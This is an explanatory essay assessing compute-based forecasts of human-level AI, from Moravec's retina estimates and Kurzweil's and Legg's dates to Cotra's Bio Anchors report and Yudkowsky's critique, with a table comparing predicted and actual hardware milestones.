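# Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI: vindicated or lucky?

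## What is a compute-anchored forecast, and what would vindicate it?

A compute-anchored forecast dates the arrival of an AI capability by estimating when there will be enough computing power, or compute, to produce it. People have used the method since the 1980s to predict when AI will match human intelligence, and most of them, including the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, have used the human brain to estimate how much compute is enough. The best-known recent attempt is Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Usually called Bio Anchors, it drew several estimates of the compute needed from living things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called the whole approach a trick that never works. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied in the comments that compute had changed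 more than any other input to AI and so deserved "pride of place" in a forecast. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up, but that the headline date, in the 2050s, looked some twenty years too late. He thought it was still "hard to tell" whether Cotra's way of averaging very different estimates had worked as intended or had been lucky.

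### FLOP, training and Moore's law

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a machine's speed. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) to train. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra estimated the speed of the human brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A computer that fast would take about 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to do the calculations that trained GPT-3.

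An AI model uses compute at two stages, first when developers train it and then when it runs. In training, the model attempts a task a huge number of times and is adjusted after each attempt. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Bio Anchors, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. It guesses at a million labelled photographs, and its internal wiring shifts slightly toward the right answer each time. The compute used for this is training compute. After training, classifying a new photograph takes only running compute, which is far smaller. Training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take between tens and hundreds of years, according to Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

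Forecasters have anchored on both running compute and training compute, and they get different dates. Older writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, as Cotra described them to Filan, estimated how powerful a computer the brain is and then asked when a machine of that power would cost $1,000 or $10,000. That calculation covers only running compute and leaves out the compute needed to find the right program. Cotra thought this was why those forecasts, which mostly fell between 2010 and 2030, were too early. That judgement looks less safe for the later end of the range than it did in 2021, since the current discussion, by Alexander's account, runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Bio Anchors forecasts from training compute instead. In the main version, Cotra multiplies together the compute a model uses per second of experience, the number of seconds it needs to get one useful piece of feedback,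 and the number of such pieces it must see, which rises with the size of the model.

On the supply side, nearly every forecast of this type starts from Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, originally predicted in 1965 that the number of components per chip would double every year for a decade, reaching 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975, Moore reported that the industry had kept to that pace, but he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years.

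Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip. Forecasters usually rely on the related but looser claim that a dollar buys exponentially more calculation over time. The compute available to an AI project also depends on its budget, which can change. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* notes that spending on compute for machine learning had grown much faster than Moore's law over the previous decade. A forecaster who extended the price trend but assumed a constant budget would have missed much of the growth in compute.

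### The crossing point

The method comes down to two lines on a graph. Available compute rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Required compute falls as researchers find methods that do the same work with fewer operations. The forecast date is the year in which the lines meet:

T = the first year t in which P(t) × S(t) ≥ R ÷ M(t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P(t) is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys in year t.
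- S(t) is the number of dollars that somebody will spend on training a single model in year t.
- R is the training compute that the target AI would need with the methods of a chosen base year.
- M(t) is the gain from better methods since that base year, known as algorithmic progress. If M is 10, the same result takes a tenth of the compute.

Multiplying both sides by M(t) gives the equivalent condition that P(t) × S(t) × M(t) must reach R. This product is effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. For the older forecasts, R is instead the speed of the brain in FLOP/s, and the product is replaced by the speed of a machine at some fixed price.

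If every trend is a steady exponential, available compute will meet the requirement in G ÷ (a + m) years. G is the gap between required and available compute in the base year, measured in powers of ten. Each year, available compute grows by a factor of 10^a, and better methods cut the compute required by a factor of 10^m.

Suppose in 2000 the largest affordable training run is 10^20 FLOP and the target AI would need 10^26, so G is 6. Available compute grows tenfold every five years (a = 0.2) and methods improve tenfold every ten years (m = 0.1), so the wait is 6 ÷ 0.3, or 20 years. By 2020, the largest affordable run has risen to 10^24 FLOP and the requirement has fallen to the same level.

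If the target needs a thousand times more compute than assumed, G becomes 9 and the date moves from 2020 to 2030. If methods improve tenfold every five years instead of every ten, with the other inputs unchanged, the date moves from 2020 to 2015. A mistake about the requirement shifts the date by a fixed number of years, however large the original gap was, while a mistake about a growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally and so affects forecasts of distant events most.

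The formula can be used without reference to the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same four parts (investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement) but takes the requirement from scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to its size and training. The biological versions use the brain to set the requirement, R, which is the hardest of the four parts to estimate. Yudkowsky's objection starts with this difficulty. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* breaks the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into three factors: the supply of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build minds, and the amount of computing power needed at any given level of knowledge. Only the supply of computing power makes a neat graph, and Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of either of the other two is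 enough to make the forecast date unreliable.

Forecasters also disagree about how the crossing point, T, relates to the date AI arrives. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, gwern read Moravec as saying that serious research can start only once the machines exist, and that results follow after some delay. On that reading, T is the earliest plausible date. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out that training one gigantic model is an unusually brute-force route to powerful AI, so T could serve as a soft upper bound, with cleverer routes arriving sooner. Cotra used the year the compute becomes affordable as a stand-in for the arrival date, and told Filan that there were reasons to expect arrival both earlier and later than that. It could come later if, for example, suitable data or training environments are missing. Karnofsky titled one defence of the method *“Biological anchors” is about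 bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

If human-level AI arrives well before T, a forecaster who gave T as the earliest date was wrong, but one who gave it as the latest date was not. If it still hasn't arrived ten years after T, the forecaster who gave T as the latest date was wrong, and the one who gave it as the earliest was not.

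### Four claims in one date

Anyone who publishes a date of this kind makes four claims, and it helps to mark them separately:

1. Hardware: how fast available compute will grow.
2. Requirement: how much compute the target AI will need, after allowing for better methods.
3. Date: when the AI will arrive.
4. Cause: why it will arrive then, namely that growing compute is what makes it possible.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. Moravec is the standard example of an accurate hardware forecast with a doubtful date for human-level AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* concedes that the supercomputer Moravec expected by about 2010 existed in 2008. Human-level AI did not arrive with it, though Moravec's readers still argue over which date the 1988 book gave for AI itself.

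A forecast can also get the date right from wrong inputs. In the worked example, suppose the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the forecaster thought, so the gap is 9 powers of ten. Suppose also that compute grows tenfold every four years and methods improve tenfold every five, which together makes 0.45 powers of ten a year. The wait is 9 ÷ 0.45, which is again 20 years. The AI arrives in 2020, as forecast, even though the forecaster had the requirement and both growth rates wrong. Correcting only the requirement would have moved the forecast to 2030, while correcting only the growth rates would have moved it to about 2013.

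A forecast's causal assumption can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist uses its size as an anchor, extends the trend in the length of ocean liners, and arrives at 2052, a date Alexander admits he fudged the numbers to get. With other numbers the scientist might have correctly predicted the 1960s while still knowing nothing about rockets. The two camps disagree most deeply about whether compute is like the length of a ship. Longer ships came no nearer to space, but many AI methods do get better with more compute. Alexander also notes a possible reply on Cotra's behalf, that knowing what you are doing lets you get the same result with fewer operations, so the model already includes it as algorithmic progress.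 Yudkowsky doubts that a new kind of AI would count as algorithmic progress in this sense.

A forecaster is vindicated if human-level AI arrives about when the forecast put it, if the hardware and requirement estimates were close enough that correcting any one of them would barely move the date, and if growth in compute did in fact bring the AI about. A forecaster who gets the date right without meeting the other two conditions is lucky. A forecaster can also be right about the hardware and the cause but miss the date because of one bad input, which is roughly Alexander's verdict on Bio Anchors. That deserves some credit, since it suggests that the method could work with better numbers. It doesn't deserve much, because almost any missed date can be corrected afterwards by adjusting an input, and a date worked out once the answer is known should earn no credit.

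Wide ranges make these forecasts even harder to judge. Cotra told Filan that the model's estimate of the compute needed spans about 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A range that wide reflects how little anyone knows, but few outcomes could contradict it.

### Has AGI arrived?

In December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When Alexander wrote *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* earlier in the year, the length of these tasks was still measured in hours and was about to reach a day. Alexander treated AGI as not yet invented, so "twenty years too late" compares Cotra's date with what informed people now expect. Those people could also be wrong, and if AGI took until 2050, Bio Anchors would look excellent.

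There is also no agreed definition of human-level AI against which to judge the forecasts. A later Open Philanthropy report that extends Cotra's framework defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Bio Anchors forecast "transformative AI", which Cotra defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. Karnofsky had in mind AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

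Human-level AI and transformative AI could arrive years apart, in either order. Cotra thought a transformative model might be somewhat less capable overall than a person and have gaps in its abilities. Conversely, an AI could manage every cognitive task while regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of physical equipment kept economic growth near its usual rate. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn gave 2030 or earlier as a median date for AGI but said he was "mostly confused" about transformative AI because the economic effects were so hard to foresee.

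No system yet meets Open Philanthropy's definition, and the world economy is nowhere near doubling every two and a half years, so forecasts of either by 2010 or 2020 were wrong. For forecasts whose dates are still ahead, we can already check the predicted growth in compute, spending and algorithmic progress, but we can only partly check the estimate of how much compute is required. Every large model that falls short of the target is evidence that its training compute was too little for the methods of its day, and Cotra used similar reasoning to give less weight to the lowest estimates. We can't check whether an estimate is too high until somebody succeeds, and even then the first success will show only that the compute used was enough, which may be much more than the minimum needed.

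## What did Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg predict?

The best-known compute-based forecasts before Bio Anchors came from Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. In a 2024 interview, the writer Gwern grouped the three together and treated GPT-3 as the decisive evidence that the world they expected had arrived. But their predictions differed, and Moravec changed his dates several times.

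### From the retina to the brain

Moravec worked out the speed of the brain from the part that was easiest to compare with a computer program. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood its circuits well, and robotics researchers had written software that did a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

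1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports on one patch of the image, so the retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second. Matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
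4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and 100,000 times 1,000 MIPS is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, which Moravec called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, started from the same figure for the retina but arrived at 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations per second, for the brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts, explained that the book scaled up from retina to brain by the number of neurons. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron ratio also varies between his works. Getting from 10^9 to 10^13 takes a ratio of 10,000, but the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million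 neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. The choice of scaling rule can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold, even with the same figure for the retina.

The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's use of the retina to estimate the brain's computing power in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Sandberg instead based an estimate on the cortex's columns, which are groups of about 100 neurons. He counted 10^14 links between columns, each carrying about 100 signals a second, for a total of 10^16 operations per second. Moravec replied that counting signals was a poor way to measure useful computation. He granted that the retina's circuitry might be unusually dense, which would make his figure too high,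 or unusually constrained because the retina has to be transparent, which would make it too low.

Moravec also checked his figure for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have been just as plausible.

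### The dates Moravec gave

Moravec's earliest forecasts were much too optimistic. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. He expected a million dollars to buy enough power within ten years, "putting human equivalence within reach". By his own figures, the price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold per decade, but he assumed a thousandfold fall over the next decade because he expected microprocessors to create a mass market.

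*Mind Children* was more cautious. Its central hardware forecast was that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano quoted this forecast in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

In the 1998 paper, Moravec raised the requirement to 10^14 and still expected $1,000 machines to meet it in the 2020s. He was vaguer about when intelligence would follow. He compared progress in AI to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He thought that at that rate it would cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century.

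In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and robots that surpassed people "well before 2050". He wrote that closing the millionfold gap between personal computers and the brain would take 30 or 40 years at the pace of the time. But he also wrote that computer power at a given price was doubling every year, which would close the gap in only 20 years. His figures of 30 and 40 years match the slower rates he gave for the 1980s and earlier, so the 2040 date left some room for computer power to grow more slowly than it was growing in 1999.

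In the same article, Moravec also made a nearer-term forecast that by 2010 robots with the mental powers of a lizard, running at about 5,000 MIPS, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary laptops were faster than that by 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot then, or in 2020. Moravec had said it would count against him if animal or human skills still eluded robots after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. By his own conversion from computing power to animal brains, lizard-level chores met that description for at least a decade. The robots may only have been delayed, which would not refute him, but their absence shows that cheap hardware was not enough to produce the skill promptly.

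### Did Moravec predict strong AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky's essay includes an imaginary 1988 conversation in which a character called Moravec says "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". Several readers objected, including Christiano, who called this uncharitable and most likely a misreading of the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer. He thought the surrounding text suggested that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

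Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasting, checked the book and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, or about 2028, and what seemed to be a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. He quoted another reader who took the 40 years as a forecast for intelligent machines themselves. Gwern pointed out that the 1998 paper gave a date only for the cheap hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument in the decade between the two works.

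The texts mostly support Moravec's defenders. In the book, Moravec predicted the $1,000 machine by 2030, and in the 1998 paper he predicted it before 2030, so the date hardly moved even though the computing requirement rose tenfold. He also explained in 1998 that supercomputers would not bring AI as soon as they were fast enough, because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s he had already stopped expecting an AI supercomputer.

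Yudkowsky's charge fits the younger Moravec much better. His 1976 essay did infer from a hardware trend that human equivalence would come "perhaps by the next decade". His estimate of the brain's speed rose from 10^12 in 1974 to 10^13 in 1988 and 10^14 in 1998, while his predicted date for human equivalence moved from the 1980s to around 2030 or 2040.

### Kurzweil's 2023 and 2029

Kurzweil thought the trend itself was accelerating. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

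Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2×10^16 calculations per second. Moravec rejected this kind of count in his reply to Sandberg, since it treats every connection as always doing useful work. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) lists the resulting milestones: the power of one human brain for $1,000 in 2023 and for one cent in 2037, and the power of the whole human race for $1,000 in 2049.

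Kurzweil expected AI to arrive later than the hardware. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in the forum thread *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he put the $1,000 hardware at 2020, three years earlier than in the essay, and the software at around 2030. In his best-known prediction, he expects computers to pass the Turing test in 2029 by holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's. He said in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that he had made this prediction in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and still stood by it. Kurzweil treats the test as the mark of human-level intelligence, but a machine could plausibly pass it and still be unable to do much of the work people do.

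### Legg's 2028

Legg published his forecast as a probability distribution, which makes it easier to judge. In a year-end blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After quantifying his beliefs more carefully, he still gave 2025 as the most likely year. The distribution's mean was 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

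Legg's forecast depends less on compute than Moravec's or Kurzweil's. He thought computer power was already unlikely to be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More compute would still help them search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. He looked to neuroscience for the general design. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, or one of several other techniques of the day, would produce models powerful enough to play the role of the brain's cortex. Powerful learned models did arrive at about that time, but researchers built them with transformers, a type of network invented in 2017 and not one of the techniques he named.

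In the comments, Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with similar expertise disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

At the end of 2011, Legg left the forecast unchanged and added a shorter-term one. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No single system did all this by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a network that could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, came out in 2022 and could not process sound.

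Legg has kept the date since then but described the target more precisely. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories. If "roughly human level" in 2009 meant minimal AGI, his forecast has barely moved in more than fifteen years. If it meant full AGI, the central date has slipped by a few years but is still inside the original range. The year he originally considered most likely, 2025, has passed.

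### The hardware scorecard

Whether a hardware forecast came true depends partly on how exact the arithmetic has to be. Supercomputer rankings use LINPACK, a test that solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Makers of graphics cards usually quote speeds for 32-bit numbers, which are less exact and quicker to process. AI programs can often use 16 bits or fewer, and recent cards process these shorter numbers many times faster. Moravec counted instructions, Kurzweil counted calculations, and neither specified a number format. Legg used LINPACK for supercomputers and 32-bit arithmetic for desktops.

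The table compares each forecast with the first suitable machine. Prices are launch prices. Graphics card prices exclude the rest of the computer, which makes the forecasts look slightly better.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted | Actual | Machine and number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: $1 million machine | about 10^12 | about 1986–88 | by about 2003 | Virginia Tech cluster, cost scaled down (64-bit) |
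| Moravec, 1988: $10 million machine | 10^13 | before 2010 | 2003 | Virginia Tech cluster, about $6 million (64-bit) |
| Moravec, 1988: $1,000 machine | 10^13 | by 2030 | 2017 | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, $699 (32-bit) |
| Moravec, 1998: top supercomputer | 10^14 | about 2008 | 2005 | IBM BlueGene/L (64-bit) |
| Moravec, 1998: $1,000 machine | 10^14 | 2020s | 2018 or 2025 | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, $999 (16-bit); RTX 5090, $1,999 (32-bit) |
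| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 machine | 2×10^16 | 2023 | not reached | Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,599: 8×10^13 (32-bit), 1.3×10^15 (4-bit) |
| Legg, 2009: top supercomputer | 10^18 | 2020 | 2022 | Frontier (64-bit) |
| Legg, 2009: desktop computer | 10^15 | early 2020s | 2022, in 4-bit only | Nvidia RTX 4090 |
| Legg, 2009: top supercomputer | 10^20 | before 2030 | still open | El Capitan: 1.8×10^18 in late 2025 (64-bit) |

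Moravec's 1988 forecasts were more accurate than Yudkowsky allowed. The 10-teraops supercomputer (10^13 operations per second), which *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* dates to 2008, existed several years earlier. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 3.6×10^13 operations per second on LINPACK in 2002 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Virginia Tech then connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, by Moravec's account, and measured the cluster at just over 10^13. Moravec dated this to 2004, but the machine was already third in the world rankings in November 2003. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of IBM's Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first computer to reach 10^15 on LINPACK, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

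The $1,000 forecast from 1988 also came true early. In 2020, Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a complete $499 games console, could do 1.2×10^13 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. But the result depends heavily on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, the RTX 5090, a $1,999 card from 2025, does only about 1.6×10^12.

Moravec's 1998 forecast for $1,000 machines has come true if we count a graphics card as the machine. The RTX 5090 launched at about $1,000 in 1998 money, although shops often charged more. But Moravec was describing general-purpose computers, and a general-purpose processor at that price is still closer to a million MIPS than to a hundred million. In the 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialised chips might reach that level first. Moravec accepted that special hardware sometimes helped, and gave graphics processors as an example, but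 thought the advantage "may be fleeting".

Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed in every number format. The RTX 4090, the fastest consumer card on sale in 2023, cost a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It fell short of his target of 2×10^16 calculations per second by a factor of about 240 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 15 in 4-bit. Much of the miss came from hardware improving more slowly than the forecast required. Moravec put high-end personal computers at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and reaching Kurzweil's target from there by 2023 would have taken 24 doublings, or about one a year. There were about 16, measured in 32-bit operations. Kurzweil's high estimate of the brain's computing power also made the miss larger. Moravec's estimate would have given his method a much lower target.

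Legg's supercomputer forecast for 2020 was two years early. Fugaku, the fastest machine at the end of that year, reached 4.4×10^17 operations per second, a little under half the target. Legg expected the pattern of earlier decades to continue, but growth slowed. The rise from 10^12 to 10^15 took eleven years, and the next thousandfold rise took fourteen. His forecast of 10^20 before 2030 looks out of reach on the LINPACK benchmark, but AI companies don't build their clusters for it. The 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors that xAI installed in 2024 could, on paper, do about 10^20 16-bit operations per second. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that Legg assumed in an October 2009 talk that petaflop desktops, capable of 10^15 operations per second, would be widely available by the early 2020s. Even the best consumer graphics card of 2022 ran at a twelfth of that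 speed in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Whose computers count?

Moravec's forecasts rest on his claim that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power" (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*). He thought progress depended on the power that AI researchers actually had. In the mid-1960s they used $10 million supercomputers. As funding shrank and the number of researchers grew, they moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. The price of computing fell about as fast as the budget per machine, so researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computer power in general grew a hundred thousandfold.

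After 1990 the power of AI researchers' computers doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars long distances. Moravec traced the change in text recognition from programs at 10 MIPS, which used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters, to programs past 100 MIPS that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

The timing alone doesn't prove that faster computers caused the progress, since methods were also improving in the 1990s. Chess is a better comparison because computer manufacturers lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stalled. Moravec attributed this improvement to a few good ideas, better tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

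The economist Robin Hanson found two gaps in this argument. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? If it depends on the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that the power of that computer had also not grown between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

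Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting were the fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on them to follow computer speed.

Asked about supercomputers, Moravec said that AI had never had enough money for one, and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories got little use. He had spent a 1992 sabbatical trying to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He agreed that pooling resources by giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have multiplied their power a hundredfold and gained about seven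 years, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic this would still have been worth doing, since each surviving site would have had ten times the power.

Moravec then gave some ground. If somebody handed a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, other bottlenecks would appear, but "under current circumstances" he still thought computer power set the pace. He followed this with a simple model. A researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS:

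- With 1,000 researchers on basic machines, AI arrives in year 20.
- With 500 researchers and the savings spent on computers, it arrives in year 19.
- With 125 researchers, it arrives in year 17.
- With ten researchers, each using a $10 million-a-year supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14.

Moravec did not believe the last case. He saw AI as the product of trial and error, and thought ten people could not try enough things in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson said the model still needed a production function, a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with given machines make discoveries. Without one, it could even imply that society should stop all AI research until hardware was cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers at once.

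The predicted date depends heavily on the assumed budget. *Mind Children* put the $10 million and $1,000 machines about twenty years apart. By Moravec's later figure of 10^14, a supercomputer reached the speed of the brain in 2005. Nvidia's $129,000 DGX-1, one of which went to OpenAI, reached it in 2016 in 16-bit arithmetic, and consumer cards followed between 2018 and 2025. Human-level AI did not appear in 2005 or 2016, so if Moravec's date of 2040 or Legg's of 2028 proves about right, the cheap machine will have been a better basis for forecasting than the expensive ones.

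Moravec's reason for choosing the cheap machine has not held up, though. He thought nobody would spend $20 million of computing on one artificial person, but AI companies now spend far more than that on training a single model because they can copy the result as often as they like. In the 1998 paper, Moravec himself described big computers at the factory training a program that the makers then copy into "myriads of individual robots", but he based his date only on the compute needed to run the program.

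## Why did Yudkowsky call biology-based timelines a trick?

Cotra meant to correct the main mistake of Moravec and the other early forecasters by forecasting from training compute. In December 2021, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the correction made no difference, because both kinds of forecast compare things too different to yield a date.

The imaginary conversation with Moravec is one scene in a longer dialogue, nearly all of it invented. Yudkowsky notes that he was eight years old in 1988, when the scene is set. He also wrote the lines of "OpenPhil" (Open Philanthropy), of an anonymous "Somebody on the Internet" who forecasts from the compute used by evolution, and of "Humbali", who keeps demanding more humility. When he challenges OpenPhil about the algorithms of the past, he leaves its answer blank because he can't predict it. The characters' objections are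 Yudkowsky's guesses at what his opponents would say, and the real replies were sometimes different.

His argument has six steps:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed.
2. The brain can't supply the missing numbers, because brains and AIs use computation as differently as they use energy.
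3. Switching from the cost of running a brain to the cost of evolving or training one repeats the mistake with a different number.
4. Combining several such numbers and putting wide ranges around them doesn't make them relevant.
5. The result should therefore be thrown out, and people who doubt their own forecasts have no reason to move toward it.
6. If a direction of error is wanted anyway, the report's date is too late, because knowledge accumulates and makes AGI cheaper.

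### One graph out of three

Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Even if this were true, nobody could predict when the disaster would come without knowing today's minimum. In the same way, Moravec had a good graph of computer speeds but no graph of the speed an AI would need in a given year, which depends on what researchers have learned by then. Yudkowsky thinks someone with a textbook from the far future could build AI on a home computer from 1995. Researchers with the knowledge of 1960 and unlimited compute might have reached AI fastest by running a vast evolutionary tournament between programs, which would have taken about 10^43 operations.

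Researchers also need to know how to use extra compute. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a machine learning contest, averaged 107 separate models. Today's researchers would put that compute into one larger network, but in 2007 there was no standard way to use far more compute to get far better results. Similarly, programmers in 1988 wrote a chess program and ran it, so Moravec had little reason to expect a separate training phase that would take millions of times as much compute as a single run. Yudkowsky worries that the next change of method could make Bio Anchors look equally dated.

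Even the hardware trend depends on the conditions that produce it staying the same. In one of the essay's few real exchanges, from about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep its usual pace for decades after AIs had matched human researchers. He suggested that faster thinkers would design chips faster. Kurzweil answered that research by AIs was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was treating the graph as a cause, when it was the result of human engineers' work.

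The invented OpenPhil replies that Bio Anchors covers this with its term for algorithmic progress, which halves the compute required every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought a steady halving time couldn't represent the change he expected. Bio Anchors estimates the compute needed for a method that involves roughly 10^13 rounds of training on a network with 3×10^14 parameters. He thought that whoever builds AGI in 2040 will have looked for the least expensive route and found one that uses compute differently, rather than a more efficient version of that method.

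Karnofsky, replying for Open Philanthropy, agreed that a dramatically new approach was possible. But neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and he saw no good reason to be confident that something else would dominate by 2040. So far, the evidence favors Karnofsky. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds no change since 2020 that effective compute fails to capture. The closest is that, in about 2024, models began to do much more calculation while answering, but he considers this change too small to count.

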